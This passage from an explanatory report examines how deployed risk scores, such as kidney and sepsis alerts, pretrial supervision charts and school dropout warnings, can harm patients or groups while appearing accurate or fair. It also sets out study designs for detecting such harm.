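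According to Liley and colleagues, European rules treated an updated score as a new product that needs its own evaluation, while the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 2019 to allow updates if developers monitor performance. They call the American proposal potentially seriously flawed because naive updating can cause harm. In the heart clinic, monitoring would have flagged the original score while its use was preventing heart attacks. The retrained score led the clinic to stop the treatment, yet it would have appeared perfectly calibrated when checked against the latest records.

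## Which groups are harmed, and do fairness checks catch it?

The heart clinic's retrained score made the average outcome worse, but a new policy can also improve the average by helping most people while hurting a few. Hospitals and agencies that worry about this usually run fairness checks, which compare a score's errors between groups such as men and women. These checks examine predictions, but a policy harms people by giving them treatment or taking it away.

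### What counts as harm to a group

As before, a policy harms a group if the group's expected outcome is worse than under the old policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues apply this only to the two groups that their score tells apart, but it works for any group, including one that the score does not record. Let Y = 1 be a bad outcome, let s_old(x) and s_new(x) be the shares of group members with characteristics x who get the treatment under each policy, and let τ(x) be the CATE for those members. If the policy affects people only through treatment, and nothing outside X influences who gets it, then

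change in the group's risk = E[(s_new(X) − s_old(X)) · τ(X)],

averaged over the group. A positive result means harm.

A policy can do harm by withdrawing treatment from people it helped, as at the cancer centre, by giving treatment to people it hurts, or by moving a scarce treatment to people who gain less from it. As an example of the third, suppose a programme fills its 50 places by lottery from a group of 100 people. It lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 12 percentage points for the half of the group at moderate risk and by 2 points for the half at high risk, so the lottery prevents 3.5 bad outcomes on average. If a score instead gives all 50 places to the high-risk half, the programme prevents only 1 on average. The group is worse off, even though it has as many places as before and the programme hurts nobody who takes part.

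A policy can also be unfair to a group without harming it in this sense. Health systems that chose patients by predicted cost passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients they enrolled. This left Black patients worse off than before only if an earlier policy had enrolled more of them.

### A score that passes every check

Suppose a hospital serves two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. In both groups, half the people have an untreated risk of 10% and the other half 40%. Nobody has had the treatment yet, and a score predicts these risks exactly. The hospital plans to treat everyone above 30%. Treatment lowers risk by 15 percentage points in group A and raises it by 5 percentage points in group B, but the hospital does not know this.

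It checks the score on its past records and finds no difference between the groups. In each group, 10% of the people with low scores and 40% of those with high scores fell ill, and the AUC is 0.70. The score flags half of each group, including 40% of the people who stayed well (the false positive rate), and fails to flag 20% of those who fell ill (the false negative rate).

*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) describes three common families of fairness checks, which require groups to have equal shares flagged, equal calibration or equal error rates. No score can satisfy even two of them at once, except under unrealistic conditions. The score in this example satisfies all three before the hospital starts treating people, because the groups have identical untreated risks.

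| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes before the policy | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Bad outcomes under the policy | 175 | 275 | 450 |
| AUC under the policy | 0.63 | 0.72 | |
| False positive rate under the policy | 45% | 38% | |
| False negative rate under the policy | 29% | 18% | |

The policy prevents 50 bad outcomes overall, but 25 more people in group B fall ill. If the hospital now repeats its fairness checks, the score will appear to serve group A worse, with more false alarms, more missed cases and a lower AUC. Many of the false alarms in group A are people who stayed well because they were treated. Improving the predictions for group A in response would do nothing for group B.

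The best policy in this example treats only the high-risk people in group A, which reduces bad outcomes to 425. It also treats people with the same score differently because of their group, which many people would call unfair. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and Feller, 2017) examines this tension in decisions about jail before trial. It shows that a single risk threshold maximises public safety and holds all defendants to the same standard, which satisfies one important idea of equality. Several other definitions of fairness require separate thresholds by race.

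Their case for a single threshold is strong for detention, because jail prevents defendants from any group from committing new crimes in the community. Detaining people at equal risk therefore has roughly equal benefit. In the hospital example, treatment has opposite effects on patients at equal risk, so a single risk threshold no longer holds everyone to the same standard of benefit.

Requiring equal outcomes would not solve the problem either. The hospital could meet that requirement by switching from the best policy to treating nobody, which would cause 75 more bad outcomes in A and prevent none in B. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Liu and colleagues mention it as an objection to some fairness constraints.

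### Counterfactual fairness measures

The misleading error rates in the table come from comparing predictions with what happened after treatment. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose comparing them with what would have happened without it. They replace the observed outcome Y in the usual measures with the untreated outcome Y(0). Writing F = 1 when the score flags someone,

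- the counterfactual false positive rate is P(F = 1 | Y(0) = 0);
- the counterfactual false negative rate is P(F = 0 | Y(0) = 1);
- the score is calibrated in the counterfactual sense if, among people with a predicted risk of r, a share r would have the outcome without treatment.

In their example, a score perfectly predicts which students in a class will fail an exam without a tutor. Everyone who has a tutor passes, but only boys attend the sessions because they clash with girls' sports practice. To add numbers, suppose 30 of 100 boys and 30 of 100 girls would fail without help, and 20 of those boys get a tutor. The score had flagged 20 of the 90 boys who pass, a false positive rate of 22%. For girls the rate is zero. The score looks unfair to boys on the ordinary check, even though it correctly predicted who would fail without a tutor and only boys got help. The counterfactual false positive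 rate is zero for both groups.

Nobody observes Y(0) for people who had the treatment, so Coston and colleagues estimate it. For each person they calculate

m(X) + (1 − T) / (1 − e(X)) · (Y − m(X)),

where T = 1 if the person had the treatment, m(X) is a model's prediction of the untreated outcome, and e(X) is the estimated chance of treatment. The first term fills in a prediction for everybody. The second corrects it using people who went untreated, with extra weight on those who resemble treated people. The averages come out right in large samples if either of the two models is correct, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust. It also requires that everyone had some chance of going untreated and that there is no hidden confounding, which nobody can check from the records.

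The choice of fairness measure matters when groups have had different amounts of treatment. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in two groups with the same untreated risks. Treatment cut each person's risk by 90%, but 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other. A score that predicted untreated risk had equal counterfactual error rates in the two groups. The researchers then applied a standard correction that equalises error rates on observed outcomes. The generalised counterfactual false negative rate, which averages the shortfall in predicted risk, rose from 0.50 in both groups to 0.58 in the group with more treatment and 0.64 in the group with less, so the correction further disadvantaged the people who had already received less help. Coston and colleagues also prove that equal ordinary error rates imply equal counterfactual ones only if several quantities balance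 exactly, and they see no reason to expect that in practice.

They found a similar discrepancy in more than 30,000 calls to the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Their score predicted whether someone would report a family again within six months if the county did not investigate. The score's calibration seemed to differ by race when they compared it with observed outcomes, because the county investigated a larger share of the cases involving Black families and investigation lowers the risk. The score was well calibrated for both Black and white families when they compared it with estimates of what would have happened without an investigation.

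Mishler and colleagues show how a score that is fair by the ordinary measure can cause harm. In their invented school district, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail without a tutor. Among the students who would fail, 60% of those in the minority and 40% of those in the majority already have a tutor. The district then adopts a score with the same ordinary error rates in both groups (10% false positives and 20% false negatives) and gives tutors only to the students the score flags.

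If tutoring always works, the district's past records contain few failures among the minority students it helped most, so the score rates similar students as low risk and the district passes them over. The paper's assumptions imply that the share of minority students in need who get a tutor falls from 60% to 38%, and their failure rate rises from 16% to about 25%. For majority students, the share rises from 40% to 52%, and the failure rate falls from 12% to just under 10%. The district also assigns about a third fewer tutors than before, so unfair allocation alone does not explain the whole loss, which falls entirely on the group with more need.

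Mishler and colleagues repair such a score by randomly changing some of its flags, with probabilities that depend on a person's group and original flag. They choose the probabilities that minimize weighted errors while keeping the gaps in counterfactual error rates below a chosen limit. An agency can do this to a commercial score without knowing how it works, though the result may be less accurate.

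"Counterfactual fairness" can also mean that a person would have received the same decision if their race or sex had been different. Coston and colleagues think this is the wrong test for allocating help. For example, a girl may be likely to fail because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Treating her as if she had always been a boy could deny her a tutor she needs.

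### What the counterfactual measures leave out

In the hospital example, the score has equal counterfactual error rates and perfect counterfactual calibration for groups A and B, before and after the hospital starts treating people, but it still harms group B. These measures don't detect the harm because they use only Y(0), and the harm comes from the difference between Y(1) and Y(0).

A second classroom example from Coston and colleagues shows the same gap. This time boys and girls can both attend tutoring, but the tutor is effective only with boys. The counterfactual measures correctly show no fault in the score, but they also don't show that the tutoring fails to help the girls.

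Mishler and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions cannot include both potential outcomes, because nobody observes both for the same person. This rules out an error rate based on who would benefit. Researchers can still check for subgroup harm, because they need only the average treatment effect in each group, which a randomised trial can estimate.

In some services, fairness checks should use untreated risk, the risk a person would face without intervention. Child-protection staff, for example, must investigate whenever a child appears to be in danger, even if an investigation is unlikely to help. If counterfactual error rates are equal across groups, children in equal danger have an equal chance of being investigated, whichever group they belong to. An agency would be wrong to take this as evidence that investigations help each group equally.

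### Supervised release in Cook County

For a time, Cook County, which includes Chicago, gave judges a chart of recommendations on when to release a defendant under supervision (electronic monitoring). The recommendation depended on two scores from the Public Safety Assessment, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of new criminal activity. Liu and colleagues used the county's data to estimate how much supervision reduced missed court dates for defendants of different races and risk levels.

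On average, supervision seemed to work slightly better for defendants at higher risk, which gives some support to the chart. But at similar levels of risk, the average effect was considerably larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic defendants. If these estimates are right, under a common risk threshold, Black defendants wear ankle monitors for a smaller improvement in attendance. This would not necessarily make them more likely to miss court, so it is a weaker kind of harm than group B's. However, monitoring is itself a burden, and it creates new rules that a defendant can break.

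Liu and colleagues say their analysis is not enough to base policy on, and suggest that other differences between the groups might explain the gap. Zhou's fuller account of the data in *Mind the Gap* (2023) reveals two more reasons for caution. The analysis includes only defendants whom judges released. If judges detained risky defendants of one race more readily than those of another, the people left in the data would differ in ways that the scores do not capture. The analysis also assumes that the recorded facts (mainly age, the most serious charge and the risk scores in broad bands) explain why judges supervised some defendants and not others.

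Zhou adds that a recommendation is not the same as a treatment, because judges can ignore it. The effect of recommending supervision for people with characteristics x is

(how much the recommendation raises the chance of supervision) × (how much supervision changes the outcome).

Either factor can differ between groups. In Cook County, judges seemed to respond differently to recommendations for different groups, even among defendants for whom supervision had the same estimated effect. Zhou does not attribute this to hostility, since the judges had no estimates of the effect.

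An Austrian employment score gave women and foreign citizens lower predictions, and therefore lower priority for training. The data protection authority had it scrapped, though the employment agency insisted that the score only informed its caseworkers. Zhou points out that the predictions alone don't show whether women ended up with less training or worse jobs. A court later overturned the authority's decision, but by then the data no longer existed.

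Zhou also searched for a better chart for Cook County that used the same two scores and recommended strict supervision for no more than the current 18% of defendants. Zhou counted a missed court date as five times as bad as a case of supervision. The new chart reduced the largest possible gap between racial groups in the rate of supervision from 5.7 percentage points to 2.5, even though Zhou had not aimed to reduce it. Allowing for some hidden confounding raised the new figure only to 2.6. These are worst-case figures because nobody has observed how judges would respond to the new recommendations. The chart would spread the burden of monitoring more evenly, but monitoring might not benefit each group equally.

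### An alert that may have cost lives in two hospitals

Cook County's evidence is observational. The best randomised evidence on how a computer's warning affects different groups comes from alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The software issues an alert when creatinine, a waste product in the blood, has risen by a set amount, so it detects an injury that has already begun rather than predicting one. But like a risk score, an alert can affect patients by giving doctors information that may change what they do.

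Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island to usual care or to a pop-up alert whenever a clinician opened the patient's record. Review boards waived patient consent because they expected minimal risk. Overall, the alert made no difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had a worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died.

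The hospitals did not all have the same result.

| Deaths within 14 days | Alert | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% | 0.89 (0.74–1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22–2.72) |

In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of the 379 patients with alerts died, about 27 more than expected at the usual-care rate. These hospitals had only 13% of the trial's patients, so the difference was not visible in the overall death rates. The trial's safety monitoring board also missed it because it did not analyze these hospitals separately.

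An audit by race and sex would not have found a problem. Wilson and colleagues had planned comparisons by age, race, sex, kidney function, type of admission and intensive care, and the alert had a similar effect in all these groups.

Three facts support the finding of harm at two of the hospitals. The researchers decided to test for differences between hospitals before alerts began at those two. The death rate there with alerts was far above the rate in the two years before the trial, which was also 8.6%. Adjusting for patients' condition at the start reduced the relative risk, but it was still 1.58.

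However, the researchers thought of dividing the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, so a crude correction for choosing freely among them multiplies each P value (how often chance alone would produce so large a difference) by 31. This raises the P value from 0.001 to about 0.03 for deaths and from 0.006 to about 0.19 for the combined outcome. The correction is too harsh, because teaching status is a more natural division than most of the 31, but it shows how much the strength of the evidence depends on whether the researchers chose the division before seeing the results.

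The mechanism is also unknown. Wilson and colleagues suspected that doctors had given too much intravenous fluid, but differences in fluids, drugs, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. They call the result "hypothesis generating" and say it is premature to attribute it to the hospitals' non-teaching status.

Other trials make harm in some settings more plausible but don't confirm this particular pattern. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that seven of ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts reported better patient outcomes, while randomised trials were less encouraging. An earlier trial by Wilson's team found more dialysis among patients on surgical wards. A meta-analysis, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, concludes that the alerts are linked to more dialysis and probably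 don't cut deaths by as much as 10%. Most studies in it showed no effect on deaths.

The deaths are a good reason to test this alert in a small hospital before installing it there, but they don't show that all kidney alerts are dangerous. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports on a later trial by the same team with more than 5,000 participants. Its alerts went out only for patients taking drugs that might damage their kidneys further. Doctors stopped more of these drugs. A subgroup of patients did better, but that result needs the same caution as the deaths.

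### Groups that nobody recorded

Wilson and colleagues could find the difference between hospitals because they knew which hospital each patient was in. A fairness check can't compare groups that aren't recorded in the data. If the hospital in the earlier example has no record of who belongs to group A or B, it can see only that treatment lowers the risk of high-scoring patients from 40% to 35%.

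A randomised trial would not settle how many people the treatment hurts. Suppose a trial finds exactly those two rates, 40% without treatment and 35% with it. Perhaps treatment saves 5 people in every 100 and hurts nobody. Or perhaps it saves all 40 who would have fallen ill and makes 35 others ill. Both produce the same trial results. In general, the share of people hurt can be anything from

max(0, P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)) to min(P(Y(1) = 1), P(Y(0) = 0)),

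which here means from 0 to 35%. The upper end is usually far-fetched, but only knowledge of how the treatment works, or data on characteristics that separate the people it helps from the people it hurts, can rule it out.

Recording more characteristics therefore helps, including those that developers often delete for fairness. A hospital that removes race from its data can no longer check whether a treatment works equally well for patients of different races. A hospital can instead keep race in its data for these checks and leave it out of the score.

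### How many patients it takes to find a harmed group

Even when group membership is recorded, a trial may be too small to reveal the harm. A trial of the hospital's treatment among high-scoring patients, half from each group, would need about 2,940 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the average benefit of 5 points. A trial of that size would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the 5-point harm in group B. If B made up a tenth of the participants, that chance would fall to 14%, and the treatment would have a nearly one in five chance of appearing to help group B. The trial would then need about 30,600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm.

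Testing many groups raises the chance of the opposite error, a false finding. The kidney trial's planned comparisons covered 18 overlapping groups of patients. If a treatment affects everyone alike, 18 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 60% chance of producing at least one false finding. A stricter standard for each test reduces false findings but makes real harm even harder to detect.

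Researchers can instead let an algorithm search for the characteristics that best separate people who gain from people who lose. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review of kidney alerts for children's doctors, describes such a search in data from the earlier trial by Wilson's team. The search suggested that older patients, women and patients with lower initial creatinine might benefit most. In the larger 2021 trial, however, the alert's effect was similar across ages, sexes and creatinine levels. These comparisons were simpler than the algorithm's, but they show no sign of the earlier pattern.

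A missing or uncertain subgroup finding is therefore weak evidence of safety. How much evidence to demand should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Wrongly withdrawing an effective drug from a group harms that group, so that decision should require stronger evidence than switching off a useless pop-up, where a hospital loses nothing by being wrong.

### Rules that protect the worst-off

Some economists try to protect vulnerable people without naming groups in advance. Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, study a planner who judges a policy by how the worst-off fare under it and not only by the average. One of their measures is the average welfare of the worst-off share β of the population,

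(1/β) · ∫₀^β q(u) du,

where q(u) is the welfare of someone who is better off than a share u of the population. If β is 1, this is the ordinary average. If β is 0.25, only the worst-off quarter counts.

If we measure welfare by the chance of staying well, the two standards lead to different conclusions about the common threshold for groups A and B.

| Policy | Average chance of staying well | Worst-off quarter |
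|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 75.0% | 60% |
| Treat everyone with a score above 30% | 77.5% | 55% |
| Treat only high-scoring people in group A | 78.8% | 60% |

The common threshold gives a better average outcome than treating nobody, but a planner who judges policies by the worst-off quarter rejects it, because it leaves high-risk people in group B with only a 55% chance of staying well.

Burgh and Melo applied their approach to American data on who gains from college. Compared with maximising the average, it assigned more places to people who were worse off, without explicit weights for particular groups. In data from a job-training experiment, both approaches produced the same allocation. Their method also allows for people choosing treatment for reasons the data don't record, provided that something else, such as living near a college, influences the choice without directly affecting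 the outcome.

This protection makes estimates less precise, because an estimate for the worst-off tenth rests on far fewer people than an estimate for everyone. Burgh and Melo's guarantees weaken as the planner focuses more on the bottom of the distribution.

The approach also depends on what the data record. Burgh and Melo average welfare over people with the same recorded characteristics, and they prove that this can only overstate how well the worst-off fare. If the hospital cannot tell A from B, it estimates that every high-scoring patient has a 65% chance of staying well after treatment. The common threshold then appears to help the worst-off quarter, although it hurts them.

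A policy can also harm people without making the worst-off any worse off. Suppose it raised the risk of low-scoring people in group B from 10% to 15% and changed nothing else. They would still be better off than anyone with a high score, so the figure for the worst-off quarter would stay at 60%.

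## How can harm be detected once a score is in use?

Detecting harm requires estimating how people would have fared without the score. Most monitoring tracks only how well the score predicts. But accuracy can rise or fall whether a score helps or harms, as van Amsterdam and colleagues proved for the AUC. Poor accuracy can also have several causes, which were hard to tell apart for a sepsis score that hundreds of American hospitals use.

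### A sepsis score that missed two thirds of cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics and fluids reduce the risk of death. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff before sepsis develops. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), and about one in eight of the 6,971 stays it flagged (18% of all stays) involved sepsis.

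Epic disputed the study, saying that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors had missed (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). These patients had sepsis and were flagged by the model, but did not get antibiotics in time. The model raised about 38 alerts for every such patient.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define sepsis. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. A score can predict billing codes well but still do poorly at identifying which patients are becoming septic.

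The model's accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. COVID-19 also changed the mix. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many. However, the 2021 study used stays from December 2018 to October 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain its results.

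Prevented cases of sepsis are unlikely to explain much of the Michigan result. When an alert helps to prevent sepsis, it looks like a false alarm, and *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes this problem for Sepsis Watch, a different system. For the Michigan model to have caught 60% of cases, the alerts would have had to prevent about 1,720 cases, or two thirds of those that would have occurred among flagged patients. The sepsis rate without alerts would then have been 11% instead of 7%.

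Treatment can also make a score look better than it is. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and varied which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
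|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the criteria. Of the alerts that came before any of these orders, 5% were correct. Flagging patients at random would do as well, because 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis. The model had less data that early, which may account for some of the drop. But an alert can speed up treatment only if it arrives before the doctor has acted, so the last row is the most relevant to patients.

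Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. Counting only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered the range slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. False alarms were still common. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

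The new version's alerts were live during the study, which may have inflated its accuracy. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those steps could help the patient meet the definition and make the alert appear correct. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch and that all four systems already had alerts from the old version. This makes a large distortion less likely, but rates could also have stayed steady because extra diagnoses offset prevented cases.

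A hospital can avoid the problem by calculating scores without showing them to staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, did this with the second version. The AUC was 0.86 when each patient counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. Even this test measures only how well the model predicts. Wong and colleagues state that their study was not designed to test whether the model reduces deaths.

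### Accuracy and the number of people helped

Accuracy also doesn't determine how many people get help. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, give an example with 100 people, of whom 10% would ask for a service unprompted and 60% would ask if the agency contacted them. If the agency contacts the 40 people with the highest scores, it can expect 30 requests. If the service has room for 40 people, 10 places stay empty, so the agency should contact 60 people instead. If it has room for only 10, people who need the service less will take places from people who need it more, so the agency should contact 30.

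Which of two scores works better can therefore depend on capacity and on how people respond. In a simulation based on sepsis data from eight New York hospitals, up to 22.8% more of the patients who needed the service received it under a model with an AUC of 0.806 than under one with an AUC of 0.826. But the simulation counts the people who receive the service without measuring whether it benefits them.

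### Comparing outcomes with and without the score

In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij define the quantity that monitoring needs. The deployment effect is

average outcome with the score in use − average outcome without it.

The retraining effect is the same difference, but measured between a new version of a score and the previous one. In the heart clinic, the deployment effect was a fall of 10 percentage points in the heart attack rate, and the retraining effect of the first update was a rise of 10 points. To look for harm to a group, researchers calculate both effects within that group.

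Each design finds a substitute for the half of the comparison that nobody can observe.

| Design | What it estimates | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Random access to the score for whole wards or offices | The average effect of giving staff the score | Places with the score don't affect outcomes in the others |
| Comparison of people just above and just below the cut-off | The effect of crossing the cut-off, for people close to it | Nothing else changes at the cut-off, and nobody steers scores across it |
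| Lottery near the cut-off | The effect of being offered treatment, for people in the lottery | Losing the lottery doesn't itself affect people, for example by sending them elsewhere |
| Random group managed without the score | The average effect of the score for as long as the group exists | Staff treat the group as they would if there were no score |
| Before-after comparison | The change since the score arrived | Nothing else that affects outcomes changed |

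Randomising whole wards prevents what staff learn from one patient's alert from affecting another patient in the comparison. A nurse who gets alerts for half the patients on a ward may start to watch the other half more closely, which would hide some of the alerts' effect. The price is a larger trial. Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so the required number grows by a factor of

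1 + (m − 1) · ρ,

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 500 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.01, the trial needs about six times as many patients.

In a stepped-wedge trial, all wards eventually get the score, in random order. Researchers have to adjust for the date because more wards have the score later in the trial. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review of nursing-related research, includes a stepped-wedge trial of septic-shock alerts by Scott and colleagues. The share of patients who met the trial's standard for early treatment was 39.0% with visible alerts and 38.9% without, and the alerts had no material effect on shock or the time to antibiotics.

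Since the alerts hardly changed treatment, they had little chance of changing outcomes. Similarly, in a large pilot described by Liu and colleagues, randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended employment programmes by estimated benefit, but they mostly ignored it. A trial that records only outcomes can't distinguish a score that staff ignored from one that led them to give useless treatment. By contrast, data-driven advising at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, though this was the combined effect of the data and the advisers.

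### Just above and just below the cut-off

Many agencies already have the data for a threshold comparison, which statisticians call a regression discontinuity design. If the cut-off is 65, patients who score 65.1 trigger an alert and those who score 64.9 do not, though the two groups are nearly alike. Researchers fit one line to outcomes below the cut-off and another to outcomes above it. The gap between the lines at the cut-off is the estimated effect of the alert.

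*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this design at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's score on another Epic model reached 65, an alert prompted the nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist. The researchers compared the 963 patients, out of 9,938, who scored within 7 points of the cut-off. The alert led to an estimated 10.4 percentage point drop in the share who needed an emergency team, were moved to intensive care, or had a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points. The estimated effect on deaths was close to zero, with an interval from a 6.4-point reduction to a 5.6-point increase.

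Several checks support the result. Patients on either side of 65 were similar in age and other illnesses, scores did not bunch on one side, and there was no clear gap at 65 among patients whose scores staff had never seen. But the result is fragile, because the margin of error included zero when the researchers added patients more than 9 points from the cut-off.

The choice of outcome also leaves some doubt, because staff decide whether to call an emergency team or move a patient to intensive care. A nurse and doctor who have just discussed a patient may feel less need to call for help, whether or not the patient is doing better. Fewer arrests and deaths would be the clearest evidence of benefit, but these are so rare that detecting a reduction would require a much larger study.

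Threshold comparisons can also miss harm to people below the cut-off. If the meetings take nurses away from patients who score 64, those patients do worse and the alert appears more beneficial than it is. The estimate also covers only people who score near 65, so it can help a hospital decide whether to move the cut-off slightly, but it doesn't measure the alert's effect on someone who scores 90.

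### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's public schools use a dropout early warning system to find pupils who may not graduate, so that staff can help them. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated it with nearly a decade of statewide data, and was the first large-scale study of such a system. Because the system labels pupils by whether their score crosses a cut-off, the researchers could compare pupils just above and just below it, who had almost the same predicted risk but different labels.

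The predictions were accurate, but Liu and colleagues summarise the label's effects on pupils' success as "weak or null". A hospital or school that monitored only accuracy would have judged this system a success.

The researchers' explanation is that much of the difference in dropout risk lies between schools. Juan Perdomo, the lead author, told The Markup (2023) that in highly segregated Wisconsin, data on whole schools or districts predict dropout about as reliably as data on individual pupils. Such predictions can look good without helping a head teacher decide which pupils to help. Suppose two schools have 200 pupils each, and 5% drop out of one and 30% out of the other. If every pupil gets their school's average as a score, the AUC is 0.72, even though all pupils in the same school have the same score.

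In the version published in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues argue that individual predictions may add little in such settings, even if they are highly accurate and even if effective help exists. If most at-risk pupils attend a few schools, the state can direct money to those schools without scoring anyone. Perdomo told The Markup that this would also be a more practical way to raise graduation rates.

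The comparison doesn't show that helping pupils is useless, because, as Liu and colleagues note, there was no systematic record of what help pupils received. Teachers may have ignored the labels, had no extra help to offer, or offered help that didn't work, and each would need a different remedy. The estimate applies to pupils near the cut-off, so pupils with much higher predicted risk might have gained more or less.

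### Lotteries and held-out groups

An agency that can't treat everyone can get stronger evidence by using a lottery near the cut-off. Suppose it has 200 places. It gives 150 to the people with the highest scores and draws lots for the other 50 among the next 100 people. Winners and losers differ only by chance, so the agency can compare their outcomes without assuming anything about how risk varies with the score. Kentucky's lottery among unemployed people with equal scores worked this way. A lottery across a wider range of scores shows how the benefit varies with the score, but more people with high scores then go without treatment.

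A lottery of this kind tests the treatment near the cut-off. To test the whole policy, staff can manage a randomly chosen group of patients without the score. This group can also show whether the score still helps years later, after treatments have changed and developers have retrained the score.

Liley and colleagues proposed never calculating the score for some patients, so that their records stay free of its influence. Calculating these patients' scores but hiding them from staff allows a more precise comparison with patients whose scores are used. Suppose a score flags a tenth of 50,000 patients, the hospital hides it for a random fifth of all patients, and alerts reduce deaths among flagged patients from 30% to 25%. If the hospital compares flagged patients with those whom the hidden score would have flagged, it has an 88% chance of detecting the benefit. If it compares all patients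 in the two groups, and 3% of unflagged patients die, the chance is only about 50%, because most patients in either group would not trigger an alert.

The hospital should still make the second comparison, because a score can affect people it doesn't flag. For instance, staff may check a patient less often after seeing a low score. Hiding a score is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether it helps, and the hospital should stop hiding it once the evidence is clear.

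### Before and after

The cheapest design compares outcomes before and after a score is introduced, but it is also the easiest to misread. Hospitals often introduce a sepsis alert along with staff training or new treatment rules, and any of these could explain an improvement. If a hospital buys the alert after an unusually bad year, deaths will probably fall the next year even if the alert has no effect.

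An alert can also change who gets the diagnosis. Suppose 100 patients a year are diagnosed with sepsis and 20 of them die. After the alert is introduced, doctors also diagnose 25 milder cases a year that they would previously have missed, and all 25 patients survive, as they would have without the alert. Mortality among patients diagnosed with sepsis falls from 20% to 16% (20 of 125), a relative risk of 0.80, even though the alert prevented no deaths.

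*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found that alert systems were associated with lower mortality across 18 studies (relative risk 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). Some of this reduction may be a real benefit, since early treatment helps. But a change in who is diagnosed with sepsis could produce a ratio of this size on its own. Counting deaths among all emergency patients would avoid this problem, because the alert can't change who belongs to that group.

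Adding a comparison group removes some of the other biases. The estimate is then

(after − before, where staff got the score) − (after − before, where they did not).

The comparison is correct if outcomes in the two places would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The review of nursing-related research includes a study by Cho and colleagues that evaluated daily fall-risk alerts in this way, using matched nursing units and tracking both the immediate change and the later trend. The extra data make the assumption easier to check but can't guarantee that it holds. It could fail, for example, if the units that got the alerts also had more motivated managers.

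### When existing data are enough

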